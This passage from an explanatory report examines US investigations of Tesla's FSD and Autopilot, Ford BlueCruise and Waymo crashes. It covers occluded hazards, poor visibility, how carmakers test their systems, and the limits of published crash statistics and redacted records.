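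Owners' complaints to NHTSA can include near misses and other errors that never led to a crash, but an owner may be wrong about which system was on. Owners also see only a simplified picture on the screen of what the car's network detected.

NHTSA has a unit that investigates unusual crashes. Jacobs reports in *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* that the unit takes on more than 100 cases a year, and that more than 40 of its cases in recent years have involved Teslas suspected of using driver assistance.

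When reports suggest a pattern, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, which Reuters' *US probes 1.2 million Tesla vehicles over suspension failure risks* (2026) describes as the first stage of a defect investigation. NHTSA can then close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis. According to Land Line, an upgrade means the agency has found enough to suggest that the problem may be real and significant. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* adds that NHTSA must take this step before it can pursue a recall, though a carmaker may recall its cars voluntarily at any time.

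Even an engineering analysis does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect. The agency looks for a fault common to many cars, so it may never publish the causes of individual crashes.

### Red lights, wrong-way driving and turn-only lanes

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25012, of traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. It covered about 2.9 million cars and began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. NHTSA grouped the most common allegations as follows. Some reports described more than one violation, so they may be counted in more than one row.

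| Alleged behaviour | Carmaker crash reports | Owner complaints | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran or misjudged a red light | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Entered, or tried to enter, lanes or roads in the wrong direction | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Went straight on from a turn-only lane, or turned from a through lane | 4 | 6 | 1 |

In the six red-light crashes, the Tesla entered the intersection on red and collided with other vehicles. At least some of the Teslas had first come to a complete stop. Four of the crashes injured someone.

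A car that stops at a red light has probably detected it, so a late view of the signal can't easily explain why the car then drove off. The software may have responded to a green light meant for another lane. Or a lorry may have hidden the signal during the wait, in which case the software would have needed to keep a record that it was red. NHTSA hasn't published evidence for either explanation.

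Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. After working with the state's police and transport authority, NHTSA concluded that the problem might be repeatable there. An unusual signal layout, a map error or a permanent obstruction could affect every car that came through, whereas passing vehicles blocking the view would be unlikely to cause a cluster like this. NHTSA understands that Tesla has dealt with the problem at this intersection, but its summary doesn't describe the fix, which might have shown whether the fault was in the map or the neural network.

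The wrong-way reports also describe different situations. Some Teslas allegedly crossed a double yellow line while driving straight, when the line would normally have stayed in view. Others allegedly tried to turn into a road despite wrong-way signs. These signs stand at the entrance to the road, so a turning car's forward cameras may face them only near the end of the turn. Late appearance is therefore a plausible cause of some of the wrong turns, but a poor explanation for crossing the yellow line.

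In the turn-only lane cases, the car may have seen the arrow late, misread it, used a wrong map or made a planning error. The public record doesn't show which happened in any of them. In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla whether the car had perceived the markings correctly and whether they conflicted with its map, but the answers aren't public.

Tesla had already recalled about 363,000 cars with FSD Beta in February 2023, partly because the software could drive straight on from a turn-only lane. The recall also covered inadequate responses to changes in the posted speed limit, and Tesla's remedy was a software update. The later complaints don't prove that the update failed, because Tesla has since switched to an end-to-end network, which could have reintroduced the error.

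By 3 December 2025 the number of reports had risen from 58 to 80, made up of 62 complaints, 14 carmaker crash reports and 4 media reports. Of the 22 additional reports, 18 were complaints from owners. FSD may have been making more mistakes, but news of the investigation would also have prompted owners to report older incidents. Publicity is less likely to explain the three additional crash reports, but they are too few to show a trend.

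Tesla needed more time to answer NHTSA's information request. Its keyword search for traffic violations had returned many unrelated records, and in January 2026 the company still had 8,313 records to check by hand, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Tesla could check about 300 a day, but it expected to prepare detailed answers for only ten incidents a week.

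NHTSA moved most of the deadlines to 23 February. In early March NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its software changes, and on 20 March it granted another partial extension. At that point the case was still a preliminary evaluation, and NHTSA had not sought a recall.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

A separate NHTSA inquiry, PE24031, concerns degraded visibility rather than occlusion. The agency opened it in October 2024 after four crashes in which Teslas using FSD had driven into sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

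In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The opening document lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more incidents that the agency still had to examine. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, because it includes newer Teslas. The increase doesn't mean that NHTSA found the problem in another 800,000 cars.

The inquiry focuses on Tesla's degradation detection, software meant to recognise when camera images are too poor and warn the driver. Tesla introduced the software in 2021, when it began removing radar from its cars. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact.

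NHTSA found additional crashes in Tesla's answers, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. It isn't clear whether the agency meant this description to cover all nine crashes. Glare or dust alone could explain these failures, even if nothing hid the vehicle ahead.

Memory could help briefly if the network had already detected the vehicle ahead. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 100 km/h, 42 metres apart, when dust obscures the camera's view and the vehicle in front then brakes at 5 m/s². The gap shrinks by 10 metres after two seconds and by 40 metres after four. A prediction based on constant speed would still place the vehicle 42 metres ahead when it was only 2 metres away. The car therefore has to slow down and alert the driver early, which it can do only if it detects that its view has become unreliable.

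NHTSA says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene. According to NHTSA's July 2026 letter, Tesla made the "FSD Degraded" warning less noticeable in 2024 by changing it from red to yellow and removing its chime. The agency has asked Tesla to explain the changes.

Tesla may have wanted to avoid too many alarms. Suppose conditions become dangerous on one drive in 1,000, and the software detects 90 per cent of these cases but raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the other drives. Only about one alert in 23 would be genuine, and drivers would soon stop paying attention to the alerts. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the software would miss more dangerous cases.

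Tesla began work on an improved version on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. Even those three might not have been prevented, because an earlier warning helps only if the driver reacts in time.

According to NHTSA's closing summary of the preliminary evaluation, Tesla also announced "direct photon-counting" in April 2025 and said it eliminates the effect of glare. The idea is to give the network the camera sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture. Raw readings can preserve detail that processing removes from very bright or dark areas, but they can't restore detail where sunlight has pushed the sensor to its maximum reading, or let the camera see through dust. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it didn't know when Tesla had released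 the update to its degradation detection or which cars had it.

The case was still open in August 2026, when NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended Tesla's deadline to 23 September for eight of the agency's questions, including those about individual crashes.

### How long the hazard had been visible

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot is a better test of whether late appearance explains most crashes. Autopilot is Tesla's older and simpler Level 2 system, which drivers use mainly on motorways. NHTSA began the investigation in August 2021, after several Teslas hit emergency vehicles attending earlier incidents.

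In June 2022 NHTSA reported that, in the crashes with video, an attentive driver could have seen the emergency scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes for which it also had detailed data from the car, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

By the time it closed the case in April 2024, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. It sorted the other 467 into three groups:

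| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle, and an attentive driver would have had adequate time to respond | 211 |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched off the automatic steering | 111 |
| The Tesla left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |

In 59 crashes the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of these for at least ten. At 100 km/h a car covers 139 metres in five seconds. With hard braking and the half-second delay assumed earlier, it can stop in 62 metres, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react can stop in about 90. These crashes were avoidable once the hazard was in view, so late appearance doesn't explain them. The car failed to detect the hazard or to respond adequately, and the driver didn't prevent the crash.

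NHTSA's findings are strong evidence that Teslas using Autopilot often hit things that had been in view for some time, but they don't show what share of all crashes involved a hidden road user. NHTSA defined its largest group as crashes in which an attentive driver had enough time to respond. A collision with a pedestrian who stepped out one second before impact wouldn't be in that group, but it might be among the 489 crashes NHTSA set aside.

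Autopilot's use on motorways also limits the comparison with FSD. Motorways have few parked vans and pedestrians, but both are common on the city streets where FSD drives. An equivalent count for FSD would probably include more late-appearing hazards, but NHTSA hasn't published one.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. In December 2023, before the case closed, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to strengthen the warnings to inattentive drivers. Further crashes in updated cars led NHTSA to open an inquiry in April 2024 into whether the remedy was adequate. Better driver monitoring could prevent many crashes in which the hazard is visible for eight seconds, but it does much less when the hazard appears one second before impact.

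### A cut-out crash and two crashes with stopped cars

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates selected crashes in much more detail. It determines probable causes and makes recommendations, but it can't order a recall.

One of its cases is a real version of the cut-out test. In January 2018 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot was following another vehicle on Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. A fire engine was parked in the lane ahead at the scene of an earlier crash. Three to four seconds before impact, the vehicle in front moved into the next lane, revealing the fire engine. Autopilot no longer detected a vehicle to follow, so the Tesla accelerated from about 21 mph toward its set speed of 80. It hit the fire engine at about 31 mph (50 km/h). The collision warning sounded half a second before impact, and the automatic emergency braking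 didn't activate. Nobody was hurt.

The fire engine had been hidden, but it came into view early enough for the car to stop. Even without accelerating, a car at 21 mph covers 28 metres in three seconds, so the Tesla was at least that far away when the engine appeared. It needed only about 10 metres to stop with a half-second delay and hard braking, and a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have needed about 20 metres. If the car had held its speed until it had confirmed the lane was clear, the impact would have had less than half the energy.

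The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, his use of the system in ways Tesla had warned against, and a design that allowed him to disengage from driving. Either the driver or software that recognised the fire engine could have prevented the crash. The car had a forward radar as well as a camera, so a second type of sensor was not enough to prevent the crash.

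Two fatal crashes in early 2024 involved Ford's BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system that uses radar as well as cameras. In February, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda that had stopped on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. In March, another Mach-E hit stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, killing two people. The NTSB investigated both crashes. NHTSA opened a defect inquiry and found that BlueCruise had been on in both crashes and that both had happened in the dark.

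NHTSA upgraded its inquiry to an engineering analysis in January 2025, covering about 129,000 cars. The agency reported that Ford had designed the system not to respond to stationary objects when the car was travelling at 62 mph (100 km/h) or more. Ford wanted to avoid false braking, which is also why many older systems discarded radar echoes from stationary objects. At those speeds, the cruise control may not slow for a stopped car even if it has been in plain view throughout. Longer memory wouldn't help, because the software ignores the object even while the sensors detect it.

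### Which system was on, and what it did

Individual crash reports often can't settle whether driver assistance contributed to a crash. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left the road in Katy, Texas, drove into a house and killed a woman inside. The driver told sheriff's deputies he had been using driver assistance. Elluswamy said the driver had pressed the accelerator and kept pressing it after the crash, but investigators hadn't confirmed this when Jacobs reported it. If Elluswamy is right, the crash could be explained without a hidden object or a missed sign.

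Carmakers sometimes confirm that driver assistance was on without saying which system it was. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, in which a Model 3 drove past a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was engaged, which could mean either Autopilot or FSD.

Basic Autopilot isn't designed to stop at stop signs, so if it was on, the car could have passed the sign without any perception error, and the failure was relying on Autopilot to stop. If FSD was on, a perception error or a planning error could explain the crash.

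The hazard may also have appeared late in a crash near Naples, Florida. Before 4 a.m. on 31 May 2026, a Tesla Model 3 hit an overturned truck on Interstate 75 and a man who had stopped to help the truck driver. The man and two of the Tesla's passengers died. Tesla's report lists the driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" and gives a speed of 71 mph, which may not be the speed at impact.

Playtech's *Șase decese în două accidente Tesla din SUA* reports that local authorities initially emphasised how hard the unlit truck was to see. A car travelling at 71 mph needs about 79 metres to stop, assuming a half-second delay and hard braking. Dipped headlights may not reveal the dark underside of a truck from that far away, so both the driver and the cameras could have detected it too late. If so, the car should have been going slower in the dark. But the public report doesn't show when the cameras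 first detected the truck, if at all.

### Missing reports and missing miles

Some crashes are reported to NHTSA late or not at all. In the visibility inquiry, Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting, so the count of nine crashes is best treated as a minimum.

Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 on 27 June 2024, seven months later. The Naples crash appeared among the September filings, more than three months after it happened, although Tesla had filed it as a five-day notice. NHTSA is separately investigating delays in Tesla's crash reporting, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

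Carmakers also differ in how much they know about their cars' crashes. Tesla's cars send data to the company after many crashes, so it can learn of a crash that nobody reports. A maker whose cars send no such data may hear of a crash only from the driver, the police or a lawyer. Tesla's large number of reports is partly due to this difference, so it is unfair to compare makers directly by their report counts.

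Crash counts are also of little use without the number of miles driven. Tesla reported 264 crashes involving driver assistance in September 2026, the highest monthly total in Electrek's data, according to UA.News. That would be one reported crash per 1.9 million miles if its cars had driven 500 million miles with assistance on that month, or one per 3.8 million if they had driven one billion. The total might have been so high because the systems got worse, people used them more, or Tesla filed a batch of older reports. NHTSA has asked Tesla for mileage with and without FSD.

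Even that mileage wouldn't be enough to calculate the risk from hidden road users, because ten million miles on an empty motorway may include fewer blocked views than ten thousand miles on narrow streets lined with parked vans. Researchers would need to know how often the cars encountered a blocked view and how often someone came out from behind it, as well as the same figures for people driving without assistance on similar roads.

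Redactions remove much of the information that could identify the cause in individual cases. In the Naples report, Tesla withheld the software version and the description of the crash as confidential business information. Hill and Parkinson raise the same concern about the redacted federal records they reviewed in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026). In March 2026, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep marked information about eight other reported incidents confidential. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla argues that disclosure would cause "substantial competitive harm" by revealing how its software works, what data its cars record and how it investigates incidents.

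That argument is reasonable for technical logs, which might teach a competitor something about the design, but weaker for a plain account of what happened, such as whether a van stood between the car and a cyclist. NHTSA's reporting form has fields for weather and lighting but none for a blocked view, so an occlusion would usually appear only in the written description. If the carmaker withholds that description, outsiders can't tell whether the cyclist was hidden or in plain view.

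## How automakers test their own systems, and what they disclose

After a crash, a carmaker can often tell from the car's recordings whether a van hid a cyclist, when the cameras first captured the cyclist and what the software did next. Its engineers use similar recordings to find failures, retrain the network and check the next version, but little of this becomes public.

### Collecting the difficult cases

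Tesla described its process in 2021, when it was removing radar from its cars. In one recording, snow from a lorry obscured the car's view, and the network lost track of the vehicle ahead. Tesla requested similar clips from customers' cars. Its software labelled 10,000 of them within a week, which Tesla estimated would have taken people several months. In the clip Tesla showed after retraining, the network kept track of the vehicle through the snow.

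The company repeated this for about 200 conditions. Removing radar took 2.5 million clips and more than 10 billion labels in all.

A car can upload a clip only if something triggers the upload. Hard braking for a cyclist is an obvious trigger, and so is a cyclist the network first detects at close range. But if the car misses a speed-limit sign behind a lorry and the driver doesn't react, nothing triggers an upload. A fleet of millions of cars can therefore collect clips of many near misses with hidden road users and still have no clips of most hidden signs.

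### Labelling with hindsight

The software that labels a clip can use the whole recording, including what happened later. Suppose the cyclist riding at 15 km/h reappears from behind the van after two seconds, having travelled 5 metres instead of the 8 she would have covered at a steady speed. The software can detect that she slowed down and fill in a plausible path between the two sightings, much as Liu and Caesar's method does for vehicles.

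Tesla showed its software tracking pedestrians in this way while several cars passed in front of them. Elluswamy said the planner must still account for people the car has seen, even when they are hidden. Such labels address the training problem in nuScenes, where the usual filter deletes many hidden road users.

The software can also infer the position of a cyclist who was hidden from the start of the clip by extending her path backwards from the moment she appears. If engineers train the network to report her before any camera has captured her, they penalise it for missing something it couldn't detect, and it may learn to report cyclists behind every van. These backward labels are better suited to teaching a planner how often people emerge from places the cameras can't see. Tesla hasn't explained how it separates the two uses.

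For signs, the method works backward from the closest image. Once the car has read a "30" from 15 metres away, the software can attach that label to earlier images in which the sign was only a few pixels wide, so that the network can learn to read signs sooner. The labels also show when the sign first came into view, so engineers can measure how long the network took to recognise it.

### Replaying old scenes

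Engineers run each new software version on a library of old recordings to catch regressions, which are failures on something the previous version handled. In 2021 Tesla was running more than a million evaluations a week on over 3,000 of the computers it installs in its cars.

An overall score can improve even when the software regresses in a rare kind of scene. Suppose a library holds 10,000 clips, 20 of which include a cyclist riding behind a van. If a new version fixes 100 ordinary clips but newly fails on 10 of the cyclist clips, the total still improves by 90. Engineers would notice the regression only if they scored the cyclist clips separately. NHTSA found that Tesla's internal documents often use "regressions" as a performance measure, and in July 2026 it asked for the definition and any changes to it over the years.

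Replay is an open-loop test, meaning the car's decisions can't change the recorded scene, so Tesla also rebuilt real failures as simulated scenes in which the car could act differently. By then it had trained its networks on about 300 million simulated images. In carmakers' private simulations, as in public ones, simulated pedestrians may not behave like real people.

In 2020 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published results from just over six million miles of driving around Phoenix, Arizona, almost all with a trained driver behind the wheel. Whenever the driver had taken over, Waymo simulated what its software would have done otherwise. It found 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects and 29 simulated ones, so counting only the actual contacts would have left out more than half.

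### Releasing software in stages

After these tests, Tesla usually sends a new version to a small group of cars and then to more of them. This catches common faults quickly but can miss rare ones. Suppose 10,000 cars each drive 30 miles a day with the new version, and it doubles the rate of a dangerous error from one to two per million miles. After ten days Tesla would expect six errors instead of three, a difference that could easily be chance. Tesla would need about three months to be reasonably sure the rate had risen, and by then the version would normally have reached many more cars.

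Tesla publishes release notes but few test results. In September 2026 it began releasing a version of FSD that can take control while a person is driving, if a collision is imminent and braking may not be enough. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving will now overtake manual driving to avoid disaster* (2026), the company hasn't published how often it expects the system to take over or how it will handle false alarms. A false alarm is more serious than in ordinary emergency braking, because the system can also steer into another lane.

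### Turning blind spots into test scenarios

Industry standards offer a way to look for failures before they appear on the road. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers dangers that arise even when nothing has broken. A camera that can't capture a cyclist behind a van is working as designed, so checking for faulty parts wouldn't reveal the problem.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. For each known hazard, engineers identify the triggering conditions, which here include the van's position, the cyclist's path and the car's speed. They can then move a camera, lower the speed or restrict where the system operates, and test whether the change is enough. They must also search for hazards nobody has thought of, partly by driving on public roads.

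Road testing alone is a slow way to demonstrate safety. If a car covers n kilometres without a certain kind of collision, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/n per kilometre. To show that a car hits a hidden cyclist less than once in ten million kilometres, they would need 30 million kilometres of representative driving without such a collision. A major software update could force them to start again.

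The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association has developed a framework for building test scenarios systematically. It starts from three kinds of disturbance, which affect what the car perceives, how surrounding traffic moves, and how the car responds to the controls. Blind spots belong to the first kind. Other vehicles, structures such as walls, and bends or crests in the road can all cause them.

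To apply this to the junction with the turning van, engineers would choose ranges for the van's length, the cyclist's speed, the car's speed and the distance at which the cyclist emerges. Four van lengths, five cyclist speeds, six car speeds and five distances make 600 combinations, which a simulator can run in a day. They would set the limits of these ranges from traffic data. If very few cyclists at such junctions ride faster than 40 km/h, the engineers can treat higher speeds as not reasonably foreseeable.

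ISO 34502, also from 2022, takes a similar approach for automated driving at Level 3 and above on motorways. The car must avoid a collision in every scenario that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The limits set for what counts as foreseeable and preventable matter, because a child who runs unusually fast from behind a parked car may fall just outside them. Makers of Level 2 systems can use the same scenarios, but they also have to allow for a supervising driver who may respond late or not at all.

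### Could a careful driver have avoided it?

Engineers define "preventable" with a reference-driver model, a simulated human who is competent and attentive. Guidance in UN Regulation No 157, which covers Level 3 motorway systems, describes one such driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to judge that a situation is dangerous, another 0.75 seconds to start braking and 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

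At 60 km/h, the reference driver needs about 42 metres to stop when the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary vehicle. Software with a half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s² needs only 26 metres. If the stationary vehicle comes into view 30 metres ahead, the model classes the collision as unpreventable, even though the software could avoid it. The reference driver is useful as a minimum standard, but a carmaker that aims only to match it gives up much of the advantage of a faster response.

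Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the conflict. In 2022 it reported results for reconstructed fatal crashes in which its software took the role of the driver responding to someone else's mistake. The model driver avoided 62.5 per cent of these crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent. Those figures equal five-eighths and six-eighths, which suggests that the number of crashes was small.

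A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows what such models can leave out. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child near an elementary school during morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car detected the child as soon as they emerged and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

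If both brake at 8 m/s², the difference between 6 and 14 mph comes from the human starting to brake about a quarter of a second later. Software could plausibly react that much sooner, and the earlier braking probably made the injuries less severe.

The approach speed mattered at least as much. Braking from 17 to 6 mph takes the same distance as braking from 15.9 mph to a standstill, so a car going 15 mph, with the same delay and braking, would have stopped before the point of impact. Waymo's comparison appears to start both drivers at the same speed, so it doesn't show whether a careful person would have slowed down earlier beside double-parked cars outside a school. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the taxi had been cautious enough for the place and time.

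### What European approval requires

UN Regulation No 171 applies to Level 2 systems, so it requires less of the software than the Level 3 rule. It sets the cut-out, crossing-bicycle and driver-monitoring requirements described earlier, and it also requires a national authority to audit the manufacturer's safety analysis and check the system on test tracks and public roads. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the system in use and report safety-critical events to the authority.

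Tesla said in 2025 that it was seeking approval for FSD from the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. It planned to show that FSD met Regulation 171 where the rule applied and to request exemptions for functions the rules didn't yet cover. The RDW has since approved the system. Under EU law, such an exemption is at first valid only in the country that grants it, though other countries may accept it. Approval for the whole EU requires a vote by member states.

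Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that the Dutch file is sealed. Drivers would benefit from knowing the cut-out speed that the manufacturer must declare under Regulation 171, and it would do little to help competitors copy the software.

### The measurements that would settle causes

Two NHTSA letters to Tesla list much of the information an investigator would need to determine why a car ran a light or missed a hazard. The December 2025 letter concerns traffic violations, and the July 2026 letter concerns glare, fog and dust.

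| Measurement | What it helps to distinguish | Requested in |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first view to recognition | A late view from slow recognition | July 2026, for glare, fog and dust |
| Time from recognition to alert | A late warning from a driver who didn't respond | Both letters |
| What the system perceived, compared with what was there | A perception error from a planning error | December 2025 |
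| Conflicts between perception and the map | A camera error from a map error | December 2025 |

For each crash in the traffic-violation inquiry, NHTSA wants a timeline that begins 30 seconds before the first violation. It should include the signals, signs and lane markings that the system perceived, the lane it planned to take, what it displayed to the driver, and the driver's steering and braking.

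A Tesla's log can help show why the car went straight from a left-turn lane. If the log contains a left arrow and a plan to go straight, the planning failed. If it contains a straight arrow but the video shows a left one, the network misidentified the arrow. If the network identified the arrow correctly but the map listed the lane as a through lane, the software resolved the conflict the wrong way. NHTSA has separately asked how FSD handles such conflicts.

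The 30-second limit makes failures of memory hard to identify. If the car waits at a red light for a minute, it drives over the arrow before the timeline starts. The log may then contain no arrow, whether a queue hid it throughout or the network recognised it and later lost it. NHTSA also asks for the system's initial status, which could help if Tesla includes what the network had stored by then. A timeline that started when the lane markings first came into range would be more reliable.

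The July letter has a different limitation, which is that its questions about timing and detection distance don't cover a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise fog or glare after either first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert the system switches off. NHTSA also asks for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

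The same measurements would work for her, but the car's log isn't enough for the first one, because it records her only once the network has detected her. Someone has to find the first video frame in which she is visible. Tesla's hindsight labelling could do this for thousands of encounters, including those that ended without a crash. A carmaker could then publish, for example, that its system recognises 95 per cent of emerging pedestrians within 0.3 seconds, without revealing how the network works.

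Under an extension NHTSA granted in March 2026, Tesla was due to supply its traffic-violation timelines in stages. It had until 27 March to provide an agreed set of data, until 3 April to write narrative accounts of incidents for which that data didn't exist, and until 17 April to provide further material. The causes of some incidents may never be settled, because a narrative written months later can't replace a record of what the network perceived.

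The answers to the July questions about recognition times and detection distances were due on 12 August. They don't appear to be public.

### The "Radar Saves Us" document

During the first stage of the visibility inquiry, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to changes in the software that detects poor visibility, and to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras. The agency has requested the related emails, meeting notes, technical reports and test records, and an explanation of how the document influenced the design.

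This is one of the eight requests for which NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September 2026, and Tesla does not appear to have replied publicly. Electrek (2026) reports that incomplete answers could cost Tesla up to $27,874 a day, with a cap of about $139 million. A single violation would take almost 14 years to reach that cap.

Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* rightly warns against concluding from the Tesla document's title that the company knew its cars were safer with radar. The title could be ironic or refer to one narrow technical case. The test records would be much stronger evidence. If they compare the same scenes with and without radar, they could show how often radar detected a vehicle that the cameras missed, and how often it caused false braking. The cases relevant to hidden road users would be those in which the radar echo came from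 a vehicle beyond the one ahead.

Outsiders may never read Tesla's responses in the inquiry. In December 2024 Tesla sought confidential treatment for its initial response on much the same grounds it later gave for crash reports, adding that the response revealed its internal analysis of how effective FSD is. A later response is confidential in full, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on the agency's page for the case, nearly all of them either fully redacted or Tesla's requests for redaction.

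### Miles between crashes

Tesla publishes favourable totals. In June 2026 it claimed that FSD was 10 times safer than human drivers (Carscoops, *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*, 2026). A fuller comparison from November 2025 gave about 5.1 million miles per major collision with FSD and about 0.7 million for the average American driver, or roughly seven times as far with FSD. Tesla defined a major collision as one that set off an airbag or a similar restraint, and it attributed a crash to FSD if the system had been active in the previous five seconds.

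The comparison group is the main problem. The average American car is older than the average Tesla and often lacks automatic emergency braking. Drivers also choose where to use FSD. Suppose every driver crashes once per 2 million miles on motorways and once per 0.5 million miles elsewhere. Someone who does 80 per cent of their driving on motorways will average 1.25 million miles per crash, and someone who does 30 per cent will average about 0.65 million. The first driver looks almost twice as safe, although both drive equally well.

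Tesla has partly answered this criticism by publishing a separate result for driving off motorways, where it claimed about five times fewer collisions. The difference is still large, but the drop from seven times to five suggests that road type accounted for some of the original advantage. A better comparison would use the same cars on the same roads with FSD switched off. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, which would help, but it did not ask for a breakdown by road type in either letter.

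Tesla's figures also measure the software and its supervising driver together. This is reasonable for an owner who wants to know whether supervised use is safe, but it doesn't show how well the software drives on its own, because collisions that the driver prevents aren't counted. Waymo tried to count those cases with its simulated contacts. If the new feature that switches FSD on in an emergency activates one second before an unavoidable crash, the five-second rule would attribute a human driver's crash to FSD.

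Outsiders can't easily check the totals against federal crash reports, because Tesla filed many of them months after the crashes, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). A crash rate calculated soon after the end of a quarter would have left out some crashes and made the cars look safer than they were.

Even an accurate crash total may not show that a system handles hidden road users poorly, because they are involved in a small share of crashes. Suppose 2 per cent of human drivers' crashes involve someone who emerges from behind a parked vehicle. If a system had twice as many of these crashes but avoided 95 per cent of all others, it would have only about 9 crashes for every 100 by human drivers, despite being twice as dangerous to a child who steps out from behind a parked van.
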